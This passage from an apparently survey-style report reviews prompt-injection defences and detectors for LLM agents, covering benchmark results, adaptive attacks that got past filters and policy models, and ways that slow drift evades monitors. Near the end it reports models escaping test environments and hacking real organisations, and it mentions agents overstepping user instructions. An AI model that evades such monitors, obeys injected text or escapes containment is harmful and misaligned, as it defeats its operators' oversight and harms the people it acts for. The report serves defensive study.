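Li and colleagues' system checks each tool call, just before it runs, against what the user's request authorises. Its guarantee covers only the data flows and effects represented in the tools' formal descriptions. The system also searches for protected data in several encodings, but it would miss a secret that a model had paraphrased or translated.

Finally, some tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data contains. Sending the draft to the address in the notes is data-independent if the agent can pass the address along by name. "Do whatever Bob asks for in the notes" is not, because the right actions depend on what Bob wrote. Even a simple plan can fail if a tool has changed since the model learned to use it. Xiang and colleagues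 therefore argue that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans and policies as they work. Untrusted text could then influence both, so they propose that a model judge each revision from only a narrow, structured description of it, and that a person decide ambiguous cases.

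## What designed-in defences cost and where they fail

An agent that refuses every tool call is safe but useless, so tests of designs such as CaMeL and Progent need to measure both how often attacks succeed and how much of the user's work the agent still completes.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

Most published scores come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office with email and calendars, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has invented data, tools that read or change the data, and lists of user tasks and attacker goals. In the bank, for example, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account. The attacker's text is in something the agent reads while doing the user's task.

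The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 pairs. Across all four settings, 97 tasks yield 629 pairs. After each run, ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and the changes in the data, and decides whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. There are three scores:

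- Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effects from the attack.
- The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The standard attack uses a fixed message to instruct the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops one particular attack, and they made it possible for others to add adaptive attacks. But many of the best-known results come from fixed attacks.

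CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) collect these figures in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, and add that CaMeL needed nearly three times as much input and output text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of utility as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

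### The banking tests

A later test of CaMeL found a much larger loss. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They used it to build an agent called Randori, which they ran on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori writes a program for the task, tests it on an artificial copy of the bank until it works, and only then runs it on the real data. The program may contain endorsements, which declare in advance that a particular untrusted value, such as the account number in a bill the user wants paid, is acceptable.

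Randori resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, which covered 16 tasks, 9 attacks and 3 models, with 3 repetitions of each combination. Both failures involved the same task and attack. The user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels help little here because the user has told the agent to follow the file. Without endorsements, the agent blocks this attack but completes fewer legitimate tasks. It succeeded in 30 of 48 runs instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another.

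The test was easier than the total of 1,296 runs makes it look. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan before reading any outside data is generally enough to defeat it. Both failures were among the 423 runs of the other 47 pairs.

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the same tasks, with and without its policy checks. Each agent had 48 runs without an attack, and the table shows in how many of these it completed the task.

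| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 31 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | 18 |

The policy checks roughly halved CaMeL's utility. They stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but with the checks off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 finished runs. This comparison probably understates how much the checks help, since a fixed attack does little to exploit the gaps they close. The CaMeL scores also come from only 16 tasks, so each has a margin of error above 20 percentage points. However, the drop in utility does not seem specific to CaMeL or to banking. TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies by different means, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

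### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Most AgentDojo tasks are short errands whose steps follow from the request. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require a change of plan. Each task also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and pairing them with attacker goals gives 560 attacked cases. The table shows utility without an attack and the success rate of the standard attack for two of the models.

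| Defence | Utility, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because its agents completed no tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a lamp, and the agent plans to search the shop, fill the basket and pay. At the checkout, the shop asks for a one-time code emailed to the user. The plan has no step for reading email, so the purchase fails. Fixing the plan in advance stops hostile text from adding steps, but it also stops the agent from adding steps needed to meet legitimate requests like this one.

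The other designs fail in related ways. Tool Filter removes tools that look unnecessary at the start, which could include the email tool in this example. Progent can widen its policy during a task, but with more tools to choose from, it often assigned the wrong permissions. These mistakes built up until the agent had almost no useful tools left. DRIFT also plans in advance, but it lets a model approve departures from the plan, and it kept more utility than the other three.

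The planner could try to foresee such problems by writing branches into the program, such as one that reads the email if the shop asks for a code. Xiang and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A coding agent that has to fix failing tests cannot know which files to change until it reads the errors, and each repair may change what fails next. If a branch depends on outside text, an attacker can also influence which branch the program takes. Better models should therefore make fixed plans work better on tasks whose steps can be foreseen, but even a perfect planner cannot plan steps that depend on an error log it has not read.

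AgentDyn is a deliberately hard test. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking, which removed the human help that several of these designs rely on. Operators whose agents mostly run predictable tasks should expect results closer to AgentDojo's.

### Attackers who adapt

Progent's developers ran adaptive attacks on the language model that drafts its policies, the part most likely to fail, and reported that roughly 0.5% to 4.2% succeeded. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent-security tools on this kind of defence. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the study three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action to the policy-drafting model as a routine step that already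 had approval.

| Condition | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent's protection held, but utility fell by about 40%, and each task needed around 15 times as many language model calls. The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, perhaps because wording meant to look harmless to the policy model also made the agent less likely to act. The low attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In the office setting, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the security result comes from the other two. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that use only permitted tools, or attacks optimised with access to the model's internals.

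A broader evaluation, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested ten defences on five models with a program that rewrites an injection over six rounds, guided only by how often earlier versions succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 7.7% against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT, up from 2.6% against DRIFT under the standard attack. Rewriting generally raised the success rate more against designs that consult a model while running, as DRIFT does. Defences that try to spot hostile text mostly did worse. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also lost the most utility on four of the five models.

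The results also depended on how open-ended the user's request was. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time when the user let a document decide what to do, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and at most 63.9% of the time when the request was more precise. Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% even on the open-ended requests, but partly because the policies or plans they derived often allowed only reading, which prevented the agent from doing the user's tasks as well as the attacker's.

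### Policies and approvals

The same policy can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. Xiang and colleagues examine CaMeL's rule for bank transfers in AgentDojo, which roughly requires that the recipient come from the user and be allowed to see the details of the payment. As with Bob's address in the meeting notes, the rule blocks legitimate payments to recipients whose details arrived by email. But if the user says "pay Joe back for the flowers", the agent may look up the price on the web, where a hostile page can inflate it. The rule allows the inflated payment because it doesn't check where the amount came from.

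Asking the user to approve doubtful actions would help in both cases, provided the user reads the request carefully. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start accepting them by habit, and note that an attacker can also target the user's judgement directly. They do not measure how quickly approval fatigue sets in, but it could arise because a stricter policy generates more requests, most of them for harmless actions, so the user gets used to saying yes.

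Even a careful reader may lack the information to decide whether to follow an instruction. Xiang and colleagues describe a bug report whose instructions for reproducing the fault would run an attacker's code. The step looks relevant to the job, and human programmers fall for such instructions too. To reduce interruptions, Xiang and colleagues suggest that agents ask more of their questions at the start of a task and learn the user's preferences over time.

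### When a summary replaces the user's words

Systems such as Progent derive permissions from what the user asked for, so they must identify which words are the user's. This is harder in long sessions, because when a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. Every summary occupied the position where Progent looks for the user's request.

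In one test, the user told the agent which account to pay. The agent later read an attacker's notice that gave a different account as plain information, not as an instruction. After the harness summarised the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When one model drafted policies from the summary, 91% of them allowed a payment to the attacker's account, compared with 59% when another model drafted them. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed it. The leading models that wrote the summaries usually flagged injected instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged false data.

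Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let p(genuine) be the probability that the system permits a payment to the account in a genuine record, and p(forged) the same probability when an attacker wrote the record. For any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it,

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ D

where D, the total variation distance, measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart. It ranges from 0, when no test beats guessing, to 1, when a test can always tell. If the attacker copies the form of genuine records perfectly, D is 0, and the system cannot accept the genuine ones more often than the forgeries.

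The proposed remedy is to keep an authenticated copy of everything the user says and derive permissions only from that copy, while the agent still works from the summary. With this change, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs. An attacker can still interfere with the copy so that the system refuses to act. If the user lets a document determine which account to use, the bound still applies unless the system can authenticate the document's source.

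Progent's software normally derives its policy once per session, which avoids the problem. Fei and colleagues instead derived a new policy for each request, because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks with a single policy, compared with 68% with one per request. As in AgentDyn, the flexibility that let the agent complete more tasks also exposed it to attack.

### Flaws in the enforcing software

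A sound policy does not help if the software that enforces it loses track of the data. Garby and colleagues found several such flaws in CaMeL. For example, a program might set a variable to "yes" and change it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is below some threshold. If the balance is above the threshold, the program never makes the change, and CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The variable is still "yes", which reveals that the balance is not below the threshold, but CaMeL treats it as public. Researchers have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

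Another flaw is that CaMeL does not track information in the ordinary code that restarts a program after an error. An attacker who can cause repeated restarts could therefore extract a secret one bit at a time. CaMeL also treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer piece of text.

LLMbda addresses this with a proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, that its interpreter enforces its labelling rules correctly. The proof rules out this class of mistake, but it does not cover labels that a developer assigned wrongly or software outside the interpreter. A sandbox failure in July 2026 contributed to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

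### Configuration that drifts

A defence can gradually weaken in a working system as people add tools, grant temporary permissions and forget to withdraw them, and switch off checks that get in the way. This can happen even if nobody attacks the system and every component still works as designed. None of the evaluations above measures this drift, because they test a defence only as it was first installed.

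The harm from drift depends on how the system handles cases that nobody configured. If an operator adds a payment tool and forgets to write a rule for it, Progent blocks the tool, because it refuses any call that matches no rule. Someone will notice that payments don't work. FIDES is more exposed because, according to Narisetty and colleagues, it treats data as trusted when someone forgets to label it. The agent then works normally, so nothing prompts anyone to look for the mistake.

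Agents can also change their own configuration. Fei and colleagues mention project instruction files that an agent can edit and that the harness loads as a user message in the next session. Hostile text in such a file could then pass for the user's own words. Making these files read-only to the agent would prevent this, as long as nobody later restores its write access.

### The cost of suspicion among agents

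When agents work in teams, each has to decide how far to trust messages from the others. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a message meant to cause an explosion. They tried four defences, each applied to every agent. Two were safety instructions, and two were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. One instruction and one vaccine only taught the agents to refuse, while the other two also encouraged them to warn their colleagues. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defence with each of five models.

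Without a defence, the laboratory avoided the explosion in 76.7% of runs. The vaccine that encouraged warnings raised this to 90%, and the other defences reached between 83.3% and 87.8%. To test whether the defences made agents less cooperative, Peigné and colleagues gave them harmless but unusual requests in 5,400 trials and recorded how often they complied. The defences tended to reduce compliance, which security tests alone would not have shown, but this did not happen in every model.

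These defences are built in from the start, but they are still reactive in that they work only if an agent recognises a malicious message. This also means an agent that judges messages by how strange they look will refuse some that are strange but harmless. Limits on what each agent can do avoid this problem, but they may block useful work in other ways.

The forum post *architecture matters for multi agent security* describes tests on teams of agents that varied their roles, memory and lines of communication across six models. The safest arrangement in one setting was the riskiest in another, and how well a team did its tasks did not indicate how secure it was. Operators therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one arrangement will work as well on another.

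### What a proof could rest on

Security proofs start from something an attacker cannot influence, such as a processor that never executes the contents of marked memory. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent whose security depends on a language model has no such starting point.

They add that it is often unclear what a proof should establish. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because its purpose is fixed, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. If a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in a software project and then to summarise it, the right permissions change between the two requests, and by then the agent may have read hostile text. It can also be unclear where to enforce a rule. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks does little to distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project.

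Xiang and colleagues accept that no formal guarantee can cover every decision of a general-purpose agent, but argue that structure still reduces what the model has to get right. Training a model to judge short, structured descriptions of changes to a plan should be easier than training it to resist any hostile text in any task. They compare agents with human assistants, who sometimes fall for phishing emails but rarely follow absurd instructions from a stranger. Their more modest goal is to stop low-effort attacks and ensure that any successful attack takes a lot of effort.

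If a program contains no endorsements, Garby and colleagues' proof holds even when an attacker completely controls the model that wrote it, because the checks are in the tools. The proof still depends on correct labels and correctly placed checks. If the model may endorse untrusted data, security also depends partly on the model's judgement. Both successful attacks on Randori relied on an endorsement.

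## How a compromised agent is detected

Limits on what an agent may do still let some attacks through. In the budget example, a policy that allows the assistant to email any address in the notes also allows it to send the draft to Eve. Stopping the damage then depends on noticing the attack. A detector can look for signs of an attack in the text the agent reads, its tool calls, its whole sequence of actions, the model's internal computations, or the behaviour of a group of agents. Signs in the incoming text appear earliest, but they show only that someone tried an attack, not that it worked.

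### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about ten true alarms and ten thousand false ones each day, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. The cause is the base rate, the share of all calls that are malicious. Harmless calls are so much more common that even a 1% error rate on them swamps the true alarms. In general, if π is the base rate,

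precision = π × (share of attacks caught) / [π × (share of attacks caught) + (1 − π) × (share of harmless cases flagged)]

where precision is the share of alarms that are true.

Published tests tend to hide this problem because they contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the detectors they built and tested had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 87.9% of the time (guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5). Yet if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, this detector would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, would be 11.7%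 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were chosen to be hard to classify.

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree, or by raising the threshold score that triggers an alarm. The table illustrates both methods on the million calls, using invented error rates.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
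| One detector (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Two such detectors agree, and their errors are independent | 9.8 | 100 |
| Two agree, but the second repeats 20% of the first's false alarms | 9.8 | 2,000 |
| One detector with a higher threshold (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 8 | 100 |

Agreement between detectors helps most when they use different evidence. Two text filters trained on similar examples will probably make many of the same mistakes, but a text filter and a monitor for unusual network connections are less likely to.

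A higher alarm threshold misses more malicious calls, and each miss gives the attacker more time. Suppose a compromised agent makes one malicious call a day, and each call has the same independent chance of raising an alarm. If that chance is 99%, the first call will almost certainly raise one. At 10%, the first alarm comes on average at the tenth call, nine days after the first. A rule that requires several suspicious events before it raises an alarm has a similar effect. But a very low threshold can also lengthen the detection lag by raising too many alarms to check quickly. At one minute each, checking ten thousand alarms takes about 167 hours, so a true alarm may go unchecked for a long time.

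These calculations treat the detector's 99% as fixed, but an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues made this point about models that enforce rules.

### Incoming text

A text filter gives a defender the earliest chance to detect an attack because it can raise an alarm before the model reads the text. However, it tends to miss instructions that look like normal business. For example, Eve's line giving a new address for Bob is hard to catch because colleagues often send each other such notes.

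*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks. Most of them had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Six are detectors, of which four are text filters and two are checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. The other six change the model's prompt or its training. Some of the twelve are meant to stop jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, rather than prompt injections.

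| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, up to 98% for RPO |
| Extra training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Text filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks based on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

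Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who collectively succeeded in every scenario. An automated attack succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of these scenarios.

The tests gave attackers plenty of computing power and, for the text filters, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An outsider attacking a company's private filter would usually get less feedback. The results show that a determined attacker can get past these defences, but not how often an ordinary attacker would. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. None of the twelve defences restricts an agent's permissions as CaMeL and Progent do, so the results do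 not apply to those designs.

### Tool calls

A detector can also compare each proposed tool call with what the user asked for and raise an alarm before the call runs. The model may already have been fooled by then, but the call has not yet done any harm.

One such detector is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which takes over most of the approvals that a user would otherwise give. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. This keeps hostile text in a file from reaching the classifier directly, and prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the call because the user never asked for it.

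The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower check on whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases where an agent overstepped its instructions.

| | Harmless calls flagged | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

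The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it let more dangerous actions through. At the lower rate, a million such calls would still produce 4,000 false alarms. False alarms are less of a problem here than they would be for a security team, because a blocked agent can usually find another way to do the task without involving anyone.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier also lacks information about where the details of a call came from, which CaMeL's tags record. It would therefore probably allow the budget draft to go to Eve, since the user asked for an email to Bob and the classifier does not receive the notes that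 contain his real address.

Users are a weak alternative, at least when they have to approve many calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

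Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the attacks rarely worked even without it. On average, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models running with no permission checks. The attackers had also optimised their injections against an older model, not against auto mode. In a more demanding test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

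Abbasi and colleagues tested a similar detector, AlignmentCheck, on recorded AgentDojo sessions. Running on an open model, it flagged 90.0% of compromised sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were compromised, fewer than one in ten alarms would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of correct alarms rose to 32.0% on AgentDojo but was only 5.4% on a second benchmark, AgentDrift, so operators cannot assume that either figure would apply to their own agents.

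### The whole sequence of actions

Some attacks are visible only across several steps. An agent's job may include reading confidential files and sending emails, but an agent that sends an email right after reading a confidential file may be stealing data. Sequence detectors look for such combinations, unusual repetition, and steps that do not fit the task.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, examined how much information a sequence detector needs. Detectors given only tool names and simple measurements, such as the length of each response, reached an AUROC of about 0.64. Adding the contents of the calls and responses raised this above 0.89, and the best method reached 0.975. The attacks mostly changed the contents of the calls and had little effect on their pattern. Splitting the data so that the same tasks appeared in both training and testing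 raised the score of the detector without access to contents from 0.640 to 0.898, because it could learn which tools went with which tasks.

A detector can also learn peculiarities of a benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where none did better than chance. One of these methods scored 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, but it had largely learned to spot a few fixed phrases in the attacks. Simple detectors can also rely on details that an attacker controls. Lengthening the injected text reduced the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77.1% to 3.3%.

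New tools can also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools to simulate ones absent from the training data, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names during training as well kept the rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. Operators therefore need to retest their detectors when they add tools, even if nothing else has changed.

Zavrak's detector and those of Abbasi and colleagues work on finished sessions, so they can support an investigation but cannot stop an action in progress. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that checks the sequence as it grows and can halt the agent before its next step. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports checks that take 32 milliseconds each, fast enough to run between steps. Its detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of problems caught, was 0.88 to 0.94 out of 1. But the test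 sets were balanced, so the detector's precision on real traffic would probably be much lower.

### Activations inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that checks these activations for signs of an attack. It can raise an alarm after the model has read hostile text but before the model acts. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes have often detected high-stakes or deceptive behaviour earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

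High test scores can be as misleading for probes as for other detectors. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes for six open models on AgentDojo sessions. In the usual test, the probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. But a baseline that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts scored 0.91 to 0.98, because the benchmark's injections came at predictable moments and made the tool's output longer.

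Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attacked moment with the same moment in a session without the injection. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the harmless moments from the sessions without the injection. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11% in applications that the training data covered.

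In practice, a probe would usually select tool outputs for a slower check by another model. If 1% of a million outputs contained an attack, the standard probe would send about 315,000 outputs for checking and the improved probe about 74,000. At one second per check, these would take about 88 and 21 hours. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal outputs, the improved probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications that were not in its training data, it caught 82%.

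A probe may also detect an injection without showing whether it worked. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) therefore scores detectors separately on successful and unsuccessful attacks. An alarm about a failed injection may still alert the operator to an attempted attack, but it does not show that the agent is compromised.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, apply activation-based detection to teams of agents. Their system, AcMAS, first averages the activations from harmless sessions to obtain a profile of normal behaviour. It then measures how far each agent's current activations are from that profile:

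distance = 1 − (cosine similarity between the agent's activations and the normal profile)

In the main tests, AcMAS raised an alarm when the distance exceeded 0.12. The tests used five datasets and covered hidden prompt injections, misleading tool outputs and poisoned memories. The agents ran on the open model gpt-oss-20b and worked either in coordinated rounds or independently. AcMAS achieved F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95 and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of harmless cases. G-Safeguard, a detector that analyses the messages between agents, averaged 0.72 when the agents worked in rounds and did much worse when they worked independently. AcMAS's accuracy stayed above 97% with three other models and with teams of 8 to 80 agents.

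Up to 40% of the agents were compromised in these tests, which raises the F1 scores. If only one step in a thousand were compromised, a detector that caught 95% of those steps and wrongly flagged 4% of the others would raise about 42 false alarms for each true one. With a threshold of 0.08, AcMAS's false alarm rate rose to 12%, and with a threshold of 0.16 it missed 15% of attacks.

Activation-based detectors also need access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model generally do not have. *DriftNet* (2026) therefore proposes a detector that uses only logs of the agent's steps. Xu and colleagues suggest using AcMAS on the open models that some companies run themselves for sensitive work. Xu's team did not test attackers who shift the activations gradually, and describes such attacks as an open problem.

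### Patterns across many agents

An attack may have only a small effect on each agent but a noticeable effect on a group. Factories have long used control charts to find such changes in a production process. The operator measures something regularly, calculates its normal average and spread, and investigates readings that are too far from the average:

alarm if reading < average − k × spread, or reading > average + k × spread

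A larger k means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this method to groups of agents. They regularly ask all the agents the same questions, measure how much the answers differ between agents and over time, and reduce the result to one number for the whole group.

In one simulation, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning from each other. A chart with a baseline fixed from an early period soon raised repeated false alarms because the agents' answers had changed for good reasons. A chart that recalculated its baseline from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided these false alarms.

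Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving false answers. When the share of false answers rose to its maximum of 75% within 10 steps, the adaptive chart clearly detected the change. When the rise took 800 steps, the baseline moved along with the attack and the readings mostly stayed within the limits. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

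Helm and colleagues prove that adaptive charts in general have this weakness. Under their assumptions, enough compromised agents can shift the group's behaviour by a chosen amount, up to some ceiling, while keeping the chance of an alarm as close as they like to the normal false alarm rate. The agents spread a fixed number of false answers over a longer period, so the change within any one baseline window is too small to stand out, and each new baseline absorbs part of it. The proof assumes that normal readings are independent and follow a fixed distribution, which was not quite true even in the simulation. But the basic argument does not depend much on this assumption, because any baseline that adapts to gradual change can do so whether or not the change is honest.

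Even a sudden change is detectable for only a limited time. Once all the readings in the window come from after the attack, the compromised behaviour becomes the chart's baseline, so an operator who misses the early alarms may get no more. A fixed baseline avoids this but keeps raising alarms about legitimate learning. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can reliably ignore legitimate change and still detect every hostile drift.

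AcMAS may face the same trade-off. When agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates its profile of normal behaviour with the activations of agents it has just judged harmless. Without these updates, its F1 score on one dataset fell from 0.95 to 0.87. Xu and colleagues suggest that accepting only samples judged harmless could protect the profile, but every sample in a sufficiently gradual attack would be judged harmless.

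### What an imperfect detector is worth

Defenders reply that a detector can be useful without being perfect. Anthropic makes this argument for auto mode, which is meant to catch enough dangerous actions to make unsupervised work substantially safer. Evading a detector may still force attackers to work slowly or limit themselves to actions that attract little attention.

The argument is strongest against attacks that need many steps. Suppose a detector catches only 10% of malicious calls. If an attacker needs 20 calls and each has an independent chance of being caught, the detector has an 88% chance of catching at least one. Assuming independence favours the detector, however, because a method that gets one call past it will often work for the next.

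Combining detectors can also restrict the attacker's choices. In auto mode, a probe scans tool outputs before the agent reads them, and the classifier checks the agent's actions without receiving those outputs. A successful injection has to get past the probe, fool the agent and produce an action that looks like something the user wanted. Helm and colleagues similarly suggest running a second chart that adds up small deviations over time. An attacker could still evade it by moving slowly enough, but a pace that evades one chart may not evade the other. Xu and colleagues add that a gradual attack requires carefully designed inputs over a long period, and any of those inputs could give the attacker away.

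The value of slowing an attacker down depends on what the attacker wants. Someone copying a large database through small, ordinary-looking requests may run out of time if the agent's credentials expire or an auditor checks the logs, but a fraudulent payment takes only one call that looks normal. The delay also does little good if nobody uses the extra time, as in the simulation where the slow attack left the other agents less accurate than the fast one did.

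## Containing damage and restoring the system

An alarm does not stop an attack by itself. After the accountant spots the false payment on Friday, somebody still has to stop the invoice-paying agent from sending more money, try to recover the first payment, and remove the false account number from the agent's memory. How much of this they can do depends largely on what the operator set up beforehand, including limits that were in force before anyone noticed the attack.

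### Limits that need no alarm

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run programs and change files without affecting anything outside. For example, the operator could start a temporary virtual machine for each task, copy in only the files the task needs, and delete the machine afterwards. An attacker who takes over the agent then gets access to those files and to whatever the machine can reach over the network. An allowlist limits the machine's connections to approved addresses, so a coding agent might be able to download software packages but not upload files to an attacker's server.

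NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends both measures, as well as routing any network traffic the agent does need through a monitored gateway. It tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. There is recent evidence for this. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations and websites. Many researchers at these companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

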